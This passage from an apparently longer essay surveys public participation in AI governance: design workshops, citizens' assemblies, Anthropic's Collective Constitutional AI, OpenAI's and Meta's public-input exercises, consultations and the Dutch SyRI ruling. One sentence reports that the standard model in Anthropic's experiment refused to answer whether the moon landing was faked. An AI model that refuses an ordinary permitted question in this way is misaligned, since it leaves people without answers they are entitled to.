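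In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making the service less efficient. Participants also came to trust it and thought it fair. But a test on old records can't show how volunteers would respond to longer drives.

The charity and the researchers, rather than the participants, made many of the decisions. The charity already wanted an algorithm. The researchers picked the factors from those that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. They also proposed the Borda count and discussed it with five participants in a workshop. The choice of voting rule can matter as much as the weights. In the example, if each group had one vote and only first choices counted, C would win instead of B. The finished tool shows a dispatcher the top 12 recipients, and the dispatcher makes the final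 choice.

The people who eat the food had no model representing them. Lee and colleagues explained that clients generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. These reasons are understandable, but accepting them would exclude the poorest people from most projects of this kind. On Arnstein's ladder, the participants were partners in setting priorities and at most consulted about the factors. They had no part in the decision to automate, and the clients themselves took part in none of these decisions.

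Participants can have more control over the criteria an algorithm uses. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a budgeting method in which a citizens' committee agrees on the fields it wants projects to benefit, then distributes points among them. Those fields become parameters of the algorithm that decides which projects get money. In WeBuildAI, the researchers chose the equivalent parameters.

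### How much power participants usually get

WeBuildAI gave its participants more influence than most projects do. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the system's purpose, and only eight let them influence the model itself, for instance by choosing what it should optimise. Only 18 projects met the same people more than once, and an interviewee from industry said that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". In 74 projects, the leaders chose who took part.

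None of the 80 projects let participants reject AI altogether. This is partly because of how the sample was chosen. If a community had turned a system down at the first meeting, there would probably have been no paper about designing it. But interviewees also said that they could often discuss only how an organisation would use AI, because the organisation had already decided to use it.

The companies that build the most widely used systems seem to have offered even less. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They concluded that participation in the labs was piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power. It was expensive, no team was responsible for it, and staff got little credit for it. The outsiders labs consulted were mostly specialists.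 One practitioner recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

Twelve interviews are too few to show what is normal across an industry, and some interviewees did not know what other teams were doing. But many took part because they already cared about participation, so the sample was more likely to overstate its use than to understate it. The interviews are also nearly four years old, and AI companies have since run larger public input and deliberation exercises.

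*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a more recent survey, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects from around the world, most of them public, civic or humanitarian. Participants had a role in defining the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in nine. The figure for problem definition looks more encouraging at first, because people who help define the problem may be able to question whether AI is the answer, which Delgado and colleagues found to be rare.

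The two results don't show that practice improved between 2023 and 2026. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions and excluded those that merely tested products on users, so he left out much of what Delgado and colleagues counted. He warns that his figures describe only his collection, not how common participation is. He searched mainly in English and German, and half of the projects are in North America or Europe. Participants who had a role at some stage may also have been overruled on every decision there.

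### Participation-washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a system look legitimate without giving them power over it. They pointed out that machine learning already depends on mass participation, much of it by people who label data for low pay or unknowingly train a system. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and objected when companies present the first two as the third. Participation-washing gives a system sociological legitimacy but not normative legitimacy. One practitioner whom Groves and colleagues interviewed described it as a company talking to some Black people, who say it's fine, and then declaring itself fair.

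Some practitioners reply that a little participation is better than none, but Delgado and colleagues disagree because a token exercise can take the place of a real one. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns of "participation fatigue" when organisers keep consulting people and nothing changes. A better reply is to make claims of participation checkable. Mushkani proposes that any project calling itself participatory should record who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. A company could still ignore its participants, but these records would make that harder to hide.

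Abeba Birhane and colleagues value participation but warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) that organisations can co-opt it, and that inclusion is not the same as participation, since someone can belong to a group without having a say in it. Even a project that improves a system for a community may harm that community, so it matters who controls the result. Better speech recognition for a minority language, for instance, also makes its speakers easier to monitor. In one of their case studies, the broadcaster Te Hiku Media built speech tools for te reo Māori, the Māori language, from recordings its community contributed, and refused to sell the recordings to outside companies. This comes close to citizen control, and it was possible because the community held something the companies needed.

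Using models to stand in for people, as WeBuildAI does, carries a different risk. Delgado and colleagues argue that such a model captures people's views at one moment, while those views change, sometimes during the exercise. One researcher told them that participants who at first wanted resources close to home later gave weight to other people's poverty. The practical defence of these models is that nobody can vote on 100 food deliveries a day, and that participants can retrain their models, as 13 did during the WeBuildAI study. But this defence holds only if someone keeps asking participants for their views after the researchers leave.

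### Models with no particular community

412 Food Rescue could email its donors and volunteers. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list, because the model may end up in a hospital, a newsroom or a bank on another continent. Several practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues had run into this problem. People gave clear feedback on a specific product, but an exercise about AI models in general lacked focus, and the company saw little use in it.

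In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Harini Suresh and colleagues proposed adding a layer for each field, such as clinical care or journalism, between the general model and the finished product. Each layer would have its own shared data, tests and rules. Patients and nurses, who can't say much about a model in the abstract, can say what it must never do on a ward, and every hospital product built on the clinical layer would inherit those rules.

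This would give communities real influence over how a field uses AI, but it would do much less about harm from people outside the field. Even if nurses wrote excellent rules for their hospital's use of OpenAI's Astra, an attacker could still use Astra against the hospital. Protection from such attacks depends on decisions about the general model, such as whether to release it and to whom, which the developer still makes.

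### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He supports democracy but thinks wide, direct participation is a poor way to achieve it.

He first argues that demands for democratic legitimacy apply to the exercise of political authority, and that developing AI often doesn't involve exercising it. A charity's dispatch software, for example, doesn't command anyone. This is a fair point against treating every algorithm like a law, but it is weaker where a court or welfare office acts on a program's output. Putting people in danger can also create a duty to give them a say, as with the hospital and Astra.

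Himmelreich replies to the example of government use with his second objection, that participation is redundant because legislatures, agencies and courts already govern the areas in which people use AI. But these institutions often act late. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) argue in *Designing for Proactive Accountability* that the governance of new technology is frequently top-down and reactive, which leaves marginalised communities little power to address harms before they happen. Their paper draws on Detroit's food sovereignty movement, whose members want local control over how the city gets its food. Participation at the design stage can address harms earlier than a lawsuit, provided participants can stop what they object to.

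His third objection, about cost, has the most evidence. Participation takes time, and people with money and flexible jobs have more of it to give, so a process meant to empower the disadvantaged can end up favouring everyone else. WeBuildAI relied on volunteers and paid them $10 an hour. All but one of the participants were white, those who answered a demographic survey had an average household income of $65,700, and eight of the original 23 dropped out because their schedules or jobs had changed. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more people from minorities. Better pay and targeted recruitment would help, but both add to the cost that already puts companies off.

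Finally, he argues that participation focused on AI is morally short-sighted, because it draws attention to the technology and away from larger injustices. WeBuildAI's participants could decide which pantry got the food, but not how much food there was or why people in Pittsburgh needed it. A defender can rightly answer that a fairer distribution is still worth having, but that defense makes participatory design a way to improve particular systems and leaves the larger decisions to politics.

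Himmelreich would focus on making the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions more democratic. For a frontier model that affects people everywhere, this seems more promising than trying to find everyone affected and invite them to a workshop. But no agency is likely to examine a food charity's dispatch software, so a workshop may be the only way anyone gets a say in it.

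## Citizens' assemblies and other organised deliberation about AI

A general-purpose model affects too many people to include them all in workshops. One alternative is a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, chosen by stratified lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The members stand in for the whole population rather than speaking for the communities a decision will hurt most. The theory is that if 100 people resemble everyone else, their conclusions after several weekends of study are a fair guide to what everyone else would conclude after the same study.

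### How an assembly works, and who controls it

Suppose a health ministry wants an assembly of 100 people to advise on AI programs that decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The ministry begins by writing the question. This may be the most powerful step because it involves framing, the choice of what counts as the problem. If the ministry asks how hospitals can use the programs safely, the assembly cannot easily answer that hospitals should not use them. Sponsors usually do the framing themselves. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, is an exception, because a permanent council of citizens drawn by lot picks the subjects for its assemblies.

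The lottery has two stages. First, the organiser, usually a specialist firm or charity, posts perhaps 20,000 invitations to random addresses. Bailey Flanigan and colleagues, who design selection algorithms for assemblies, reported in 2021 that typically only 2–5% of people say yes. The organiser then draws members from the volunteers so that the assembly matches the population on certain traits. If 600 people volunteer for 100 seats and half of them have degrees, in a country where 30% of adults do, the organiser draws 30 graduates and 70 others. A graduate who volunteers then has a 10% chance of a seat and a non-graduate about 23%. The organiser decides which traits to balance, so an assembly with the right mix of ages and degrees could still consist mostly of people who like AI if attitudes to AI weren't among them.

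Over the following weekends the members hear witnesses. The organiser or an advisory board picks most of them, though good assemblies let members ask for more. Choosing witnesses is harder than usual for AI because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them. Between hearings the members talk in groups of about eight, with a facilitator who encourages quiet people to speak and keeps loud ones from dominating.

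The members then draft recommendations, often with staff who merge overlapping proposals and tidy the wording, and vote on them. If a recommendation needs 80% support, 21 of the 100 members can block it, so a high threshold favours cautious proposals.

Finally, the assembly hands its report to the ministry, which in most countries is free to accept or reject it. Ireland's 2016–2018 assembly recommended legalising abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum, and voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a 2019–2020 climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected some, and his government weakened others. Ostbelgien's parliament must debate its assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them.

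### Polis and Collective Constitutional AI

AI companies have mostly run shorter online exercises with no drafting stage. The best documented is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers asked 1,002 American adults to write rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result.

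A survey company recruited a sample that matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure suggests the screen could have removed a large share of the public.

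Participants used Polis, an open-source program for mapping opinion in large groups. It shows each person one short statement at a time, and the person votes to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to one another, so there is no argument thread for a few people to dominate. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements and required 30 votes before anyone could add their own. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

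The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant statements, which left 275 statements. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a model's principles would not give it the means to report anything. That was reasonable for a training experiment, but it meant that participants could influence only how the model talks, not what the company builds or stops building.

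Polis then looks for groups of people who vote alike. It uses principal components analysis, a method for finding the directions along which people differ most, to place each participant on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm sorts neighbours into groups. Here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement *s*:

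GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Suppose group A has 650 members and group B has 350. If 98% of A and 66% of B agree with a statement, it has about 87% support overall but scores only 0.65. A statement that 86% of each group supports is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.74. The researchers took the top-ranked public statements until they had 95, to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would get in.

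*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as more democratic than the usual training but still a form of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' support protects a minority only if the clustering identifies it as a group. If a religious minority made up 5% of both groups and unanimously opposed a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would still score 0.90. The method also discards whatever the two groups disagree about, which is where people most need a fair way to decide.

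### What the public's principles did to the model

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles in place of some human ratings. The model answers prompts that invite harmful replies, then criticises and rewrites its answers using a principle. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers use these choices to train the final model. Because the model chooses between answers, Huang and colleagues reworded "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness.

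The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
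| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| Match with the opinions of US political groups | 2–3 points lower for every group | 2–3 points higher for every group |

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and harmless. The public model's political opinions resembled the public's less than the standard model's did, even though its rules came from the public. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, as a rule about impartiality might lead it to do. It was more willing to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

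The experiment shows that a company can put public input into a model without making it less capable, but it is weaker evidence that the model follows that input. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. Participants also did not say what should happen when two principles conflict, for example when the most honest answer is not the friendliest, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

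Anthropic used little of this research in its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution that it published in January 2026.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey of 1,000 people

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. OpenAI said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now. The teams tried video discussions, online votes and systems that summarise opinions. The Odyssean Institute, a research group that promotes its own method of deliberation, objected that OpenAI took AI's place in society for granted in its call for proposals, and that the experiments had no connection to decisions about releasing models.

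A later project, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), dealt with rules that the company actually uses. These are set out in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Researchers recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, across 19 countries, with a third in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec itself, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers, and explained each ranking.

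To compare these rankings with the existing rules, the researchers had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been trained on human preference data, which could affect how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect this training and not the text of the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

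Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Despite substantial support among participants, it refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale targeted manipulation. It also postponed a decision on allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported.

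OpenAI had a reasonable case for overruling the participants. They judged one conversation at a time, and a single tailored message looks harmless, though ten million might not. But they had no chance to consider that argument, as members of an assembly would have had. Nobody asked them about the final amendments either, so OpenAI could not be sure that these matched what they meant.

### Meta's community forums

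Meta has run the largest series of deliberations by any AI company. Its forums use deliberative polling, a method developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and answer the survey again. Participants do not write recommendations, so the people who draft the survey decide which options they can choose from. The participant numbers below come from Meta. The number for the metaverse forum comes from an earlier version of the company's *Community Forums* page.

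| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Misleading climate content | 5 | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in the metaverse | 32 | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | Principles for AI chatbots | 4 | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | How AI agents should deal with users | 5 | 887 |
| November 2025 | Uses and limits of AI agents | 2 | 503 |

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 forum, in which participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video over one weekend. Software ran the discussions by controlling the queue of speakers, prompting people who had said nothing and stepping in if someone was rude. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. The agenda contained 38 proposals, so even 12 hours of discussion would have left less than 20 minutes for each. They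 addressed questions such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with one.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with guiding features that tell users when they are dealing with AI. The company also says the forum helped a design team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents and informed its approach to chatbot memory, which participants supported as long as users knew about it. These are Meta's own claims, and it's hard to tell what the company would have done without the forum.

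The 2025 forum involved six companies: Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants from India and the United States favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but were more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, published in March 2026, lists these findings but does not name any product that changed as a result.

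### Is this market research?

The Odyssean Institute thinks OpenAI's programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good". Companies have always asked customers what they want, and a firm that surveys people about how its chatbot should behave and then does what it wants has not shared any power. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by the organisation's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, who made a similar case. She pointed out that the companies set the agenda and are not bound by the results, and that the exercises fall short of established standards, for instance by filtering out people who know nothing about AI. She asked whether a process could ever provide real oversight of the organisation that commissioned it.

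Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, told Democracy Technologies before the 2023 results came out that the company's commitment to using such input was "very real". *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), written after he left Meta, argues more broadly that the public should define values and priorities while experts work out the technical means, much as Christiano suggested, and that listening to people rebuilds their trust. Rose cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 while the digital minister Audrey Tang was expanding online consultation. But Taiwan also changed its governing party in those years and handled the first months of Covid-19 unusually well, so the rise can't be credited entirely to the consultations.

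A better reply is that most market research is secret, whereas Stanford publishes the results of Meta's forums, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released their data. Broxmeyer wrote for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the company published the results so that governments, researchers and other companies could use them too. After criticism, Meta also promised to disclose more about what it did with the results, and Stanford arranged calls to tell past participants, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Such disclosure makes it easier to notice when a company ignores its own forum. Chwalisz herself called the experiments important building blocks.

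By Bovens's definition of accountability, though, the companies have provided little more than information. Participants cannot require a company to explain itself, and a company faces no consequences for disregarding them. A company could answer much of the objection by promising in advance either to adopt any proposal that reaches a stated level of support or to publish its reasons for refusing. It would also have to let someone else set the question. A forum that could discuss whether to release a model, as well as how the model should greet people, would be clearly different from market research.

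### Panels run by governments and campaigners

The criticism that these panels are market research applies less to public bodies, which do not sell chatbots. But public bodies can make a panel ineffective in other ways, such as by convening it too late. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council, the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI in Europe over three weekends. They produced broad messages for the EU's leaders, but negotiators had already agreed on the main content of the AI Act in December 2023.

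The European Commission now runs its own citizens' panels. In 2023 a panel on virtual worlds reported a few months before the Commission published a strategy on the same subject, which gave officials time to use its recommendations. The Brussels Times reported that the more recent European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states, who met three times over three months and gave the Commission 23 recommendations. AI was one subject among many, along with social media, media literacy, inequality and preparing for crises. The panel's requests included reliable information, safer online spaces and more transparent political decisions.

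The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work on democratic resilience and build on the European Democracy Shield, a plan it had presented in November 2025. This commits the Commission to very little, since a commissioner could read all 23 recommendations, adopt none and still say they had informed her work. The breadth of the subject gives officials further latitude. A request for more media literacy, for example, leaves them to decide almost everything about how to provide it.

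Local assemblies can ask narrower questions. Rose mentions civic assemblies or panels on AI in Snohomish County, Washington, and in Utah. Chwalisz argues that local and regional governments are often better placed than global bodies because they know their own services and can test a policy and change it. A city can follow an assembly's advice on cameras in its schools, but it has no power over whether OpenAI releases a model.

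For this reason, some campaigners want deliberation at the international level. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation a central part of international AI governance. Its main target is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested parties that first met in Geneva in July 2026. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting, and on 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Landemore and Tang have proposed an assembly on the pace of AI development.

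The campaign's model would let many local assemblies contribute to one global discussion, which might reach people whom a single panel would miss. But even if governments accepted every recommendation for a citizens' track, ordinary people would gain a voice in the Global Dialogue, which does not make binding rules and cannot itself restrict what companies do.

### AI as a mediator

Assemblies are small partly because facilitators can deal with only a few people at a time. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether a language model could do part of a facilitator's work. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion.

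The system works with a small group on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. Each member writes a private opinion. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the members the statements that do best. The members rank these statements and write criticisms. The system then uses the criticisms to produce a revised set, and the members vote again.

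Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups ended less divided than they began, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms while still following the majority. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

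The human mediators were other participants who received a bonus for writing statements the group liked, so the machine beat motivated amateurs rather than professional facilitators. The members also never spoke to each other. They may have converged because the machine found a real compromise or because its wording was vague enough for everyone to accept, and a vote on the wording can't always show which. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues suggested that such systems might ease a conflict Fishkin had identified between mass participation, equality and serious deliberation, but also discussed the method's limits.

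One of OpenAI's grants paid for a different approach. In *Generative Social Choice*, Sara Fish and colleagues used a language model to produce five statements that together represented people's views on personalised chatbots. Of 100 Americans who then judged the list, 93 said it represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". A list is useful because it can show disagreements that a single consensus statement would hide.

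The Odyssean Institute warns that relying on AI could expose deliberation to technical failure and capture by private interests. The risk is most obvious when the subject is AI, because a company's model might summarise a debate about whether to restrict that company. A slight bias in the summaries would benefit the company and be hard for participants to detect. Organisers could reduce the danger by running models from several developers and publishing the original comments so that anyone could check the summaries.

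### Whether deliberation changes views about AI

The 2023 Meta forum provides some of the best evidence on this. Chang and colleagues asked participants before and after the weekend whether AI has a positive impact.

| Share who said yes | Spain | United States | Germany | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the weekend | 65.8% | 49.8% | 56.4% | 77.6% |
| After the weekend | 74.6% | 54.4% | 61.0% | 81.7% |
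| Rise in points | 8.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Participants also became more critical in some ways. The share in Spain and the United States who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. The views of chatbot users and non-users converged on most questions. By contrast, the experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly changed their views after four months of argument. The forum may have changed more minds because most of its participants had not yet formed firm views and had no reputation to defend.

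A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without deliberating, so that Chang and colleagues could separate the effect of the forum from other influences. The comparison is imperfect because about 74% of the control group completed the second survey, but only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may have been more likely to come to view them favourably. A company that sells AI also paid for the event. Outsiders checked the materials, but nobody has repeated the forum with materials from a sponsor that wants AI restricted.

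### Cost, scale and the people who don't come

Face-to-face assemblies are expensive. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 with 108 members, cost about £520,000, or £4,800 a member. The French climate assembly cost more than €5 million for 150 members. These sums are small for a government deciding how a health service will use AI, but they would be a large burden for a town, and no government could pay them for every new model. Online forums cost far less per person, but they usually give people less time and exclude those who are uncomfortable with the technology.

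A random sample of 150 people can represent large groups well but may miss small ones. If a system harms one European in 200, which is more than two million people, a random panel of 150 has a 47% chance of including none of them. Stratifying the sample would help only if the organisers already knew whom the system harms. Participatory design starts with the people harmed. An assembly can call them as non-voting witnesses, which partly makes up for their absence from the panel.

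Self-selection is a more serious problem than size. In the 2023 forum, a polling company interviewed 16,344 people who had already signed up to answer surveys. A third were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited turned up, so only about 13% of the original group would have come even if everyone interested had been invited. Chang and colleagues called the participants "highly representative" and weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education. Yet 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar before the event. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults in February 2024, only 23% had ever used ChatGPT. The two questions were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the forum attracted people who already liked chatbots, and weighting by age would not correct that.

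Most campaigners for citizens' assemblies think the main defect of assemblies is that their conclusions aren't binding. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont gave a reason to keep them non-binding in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Assembly members change their minds because of evidence and arguments that the rest of the public hasn't heard. If their conclusions were binding, millions of people would have to defer to 150 strangers they did not choose and cannot remove. Deferring to experts raises a similar problem. Landemore replied to this kind of worry in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery, unlike an election, gives everyone an equal chance to serve.

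Lafont's objection does not apply to a duty to respond. If a regulator or company had to answer each recommendation publicly, with reasons, by a fixed date, the assembly would not rule anyone, but it would be harder to ignore. Ostbelgien already works roughly this way. An assembly's proposals could also go to a referendum, as happened in Ireland, so that voters who had never attended a session would make the final decision.

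## Consultations, elections, ballots and courts

Most people will never sit on a citizens' assembly or join a design workshop, but they can still answer a government consultation, vote or go to court to object to a decision others have made. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thought democracy depends on this power to contest decisions as much as on taking part.

### Authors and editors

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that never happens. A welfare claimant whose caseworker could stop her payments for any reason is unfree in this sense, however kind the caseworker is. Elections give her some protection, but a majority can dominate a minority too. In a 2000 essay, Pettit therefore argued that the people need to be not only the law's authors, who elect the government,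 but also its editors, who challenge what the government does.

Contestation in this sense requires official reasons that people can examine, a channel for objections, and an impartial body to hear them. Someone who had no part in designing a rule still has some control over it if she can challenge it and win. Pettit thought that challengers should get a fair hearing, though not that all of them should win.

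Letting people challenge decisions requires much less of them than participation does, which makes it attractive for a technology that affects almost everyone. But people can only challenge decisions they know about.

### Three consultations on AI

In a public consultation, officials publish a proposal or a list of questions and invite anyone to comment. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three consultations. The American one covered AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can freely download. Colombia's covered a national plan for adopting AI, and Australia's covered rules for using it responsibly.

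| | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 | Australia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | About a month | Just over a week | About two months |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of public responses) |
| What officials did next | Issued a report that did not show how comments had influenced it | Issued the final plan six days later, with the draft's structure and content intact | Issued an interim response that matched concerns to planned measures |

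None of the three governments tried hard to reach people beyond the usual participants. American officials announced their consultation, which had 52 sub-questions, at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. Colombia's ministry posted a link to the form but didn't attach the draft plan, which one respondent had trouble finding. Australia did more, including holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants. Its consultation coincided with an official inquiry's report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automation to demand money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think this may have made Australians more willing to respond.

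Aaronson and Moreno stress that far less than 1% of each population took part. Low turnout matters if officials treat the comments as a sample of public opinion, but if officials have to answer objections, a single good one can be enough. Aaronson and Moreno also conclude that none of the governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which replied to specific suggestions, including one from an anonymous individual, and set up a temporary expert group after people called for specialist oversight.

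Still, nothing forced Australia to reply. When an American agency makes a binding rule, it must consider the public's comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. The consultation on model weights led to a report rather than a rule, so commenters had no such remedy and, in Pettit's terms, had a channel but no impartial body to hear them.

### How Dutch campaigners stopped SyRI

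A court can provide that hearing, as the Dutch case over System Risk Indication (SyRI) showed. SyRI was a government program to detect welfare and tax fraud. Public bodies chose an area to investigate and pooled their records on residents, including data on work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing. A risk model then flagged people for investigation. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not routinely tell people that the model had flagged them, and they kept the model secret, arguing that fraudsters would learn to evade it.

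A coalition of civil rights groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state together with two well-known writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them. They argued that SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled in the claimants' favour. It accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud and could use new technology to do it. But it held that the law behind SyRI failed to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the model worked. It also saw a risk that the system would discriminate against people in poorer areas. The court declared that the law had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

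The residents of those neighbourhoods had not designed SyRI. Parliament had passed the law with little opposition, so the ordinary democratic process had failed to protect the people the law exposed. The judges did not have to design a replacement for the system.

The victory had limits. By then the law had been in force for about five years, and people who didn't know they were under suspicion needed organisations with lawyers to act for them. The court also left parliament free to try again, and in 2024 parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies and private organisations, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

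A lawsuit over a frontier model would be harder. The European Convention binds states, not companies directly, and before an attack there may be no victim who can sue. A Kenyan hospital that wanted to stop the release of OpenAI's Astra would have to persuade a foreign court that a possible future attack gave it grounds to sue, and then prove that the model's safeguards were inadequate. The judges would probably have to rely on expert witnesses, some of them from the company.

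### AI in the November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026 American voters gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from NBC, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) puts the figure at over half. American networks have often shared one exit poll, so these findings may not be independent.

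The 56% figure is easy to overinterpret because it covers AI and data centres together, so someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about superintelligence would both count towards it. CBS News also says that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, but find it unclear what lawmakers will do with it. Elections rarely settle that, because each voter must choose one candidate for every issue at once. In Michigan, for example, William Lawrence won a House seat after a campaign centred on opposing local data centres. He had also called for a pause in AI development. Some of his voters may have supported both positions, while others may have wanted only cheaper electricity or a Democratic Congress.

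### The data-centre ballots

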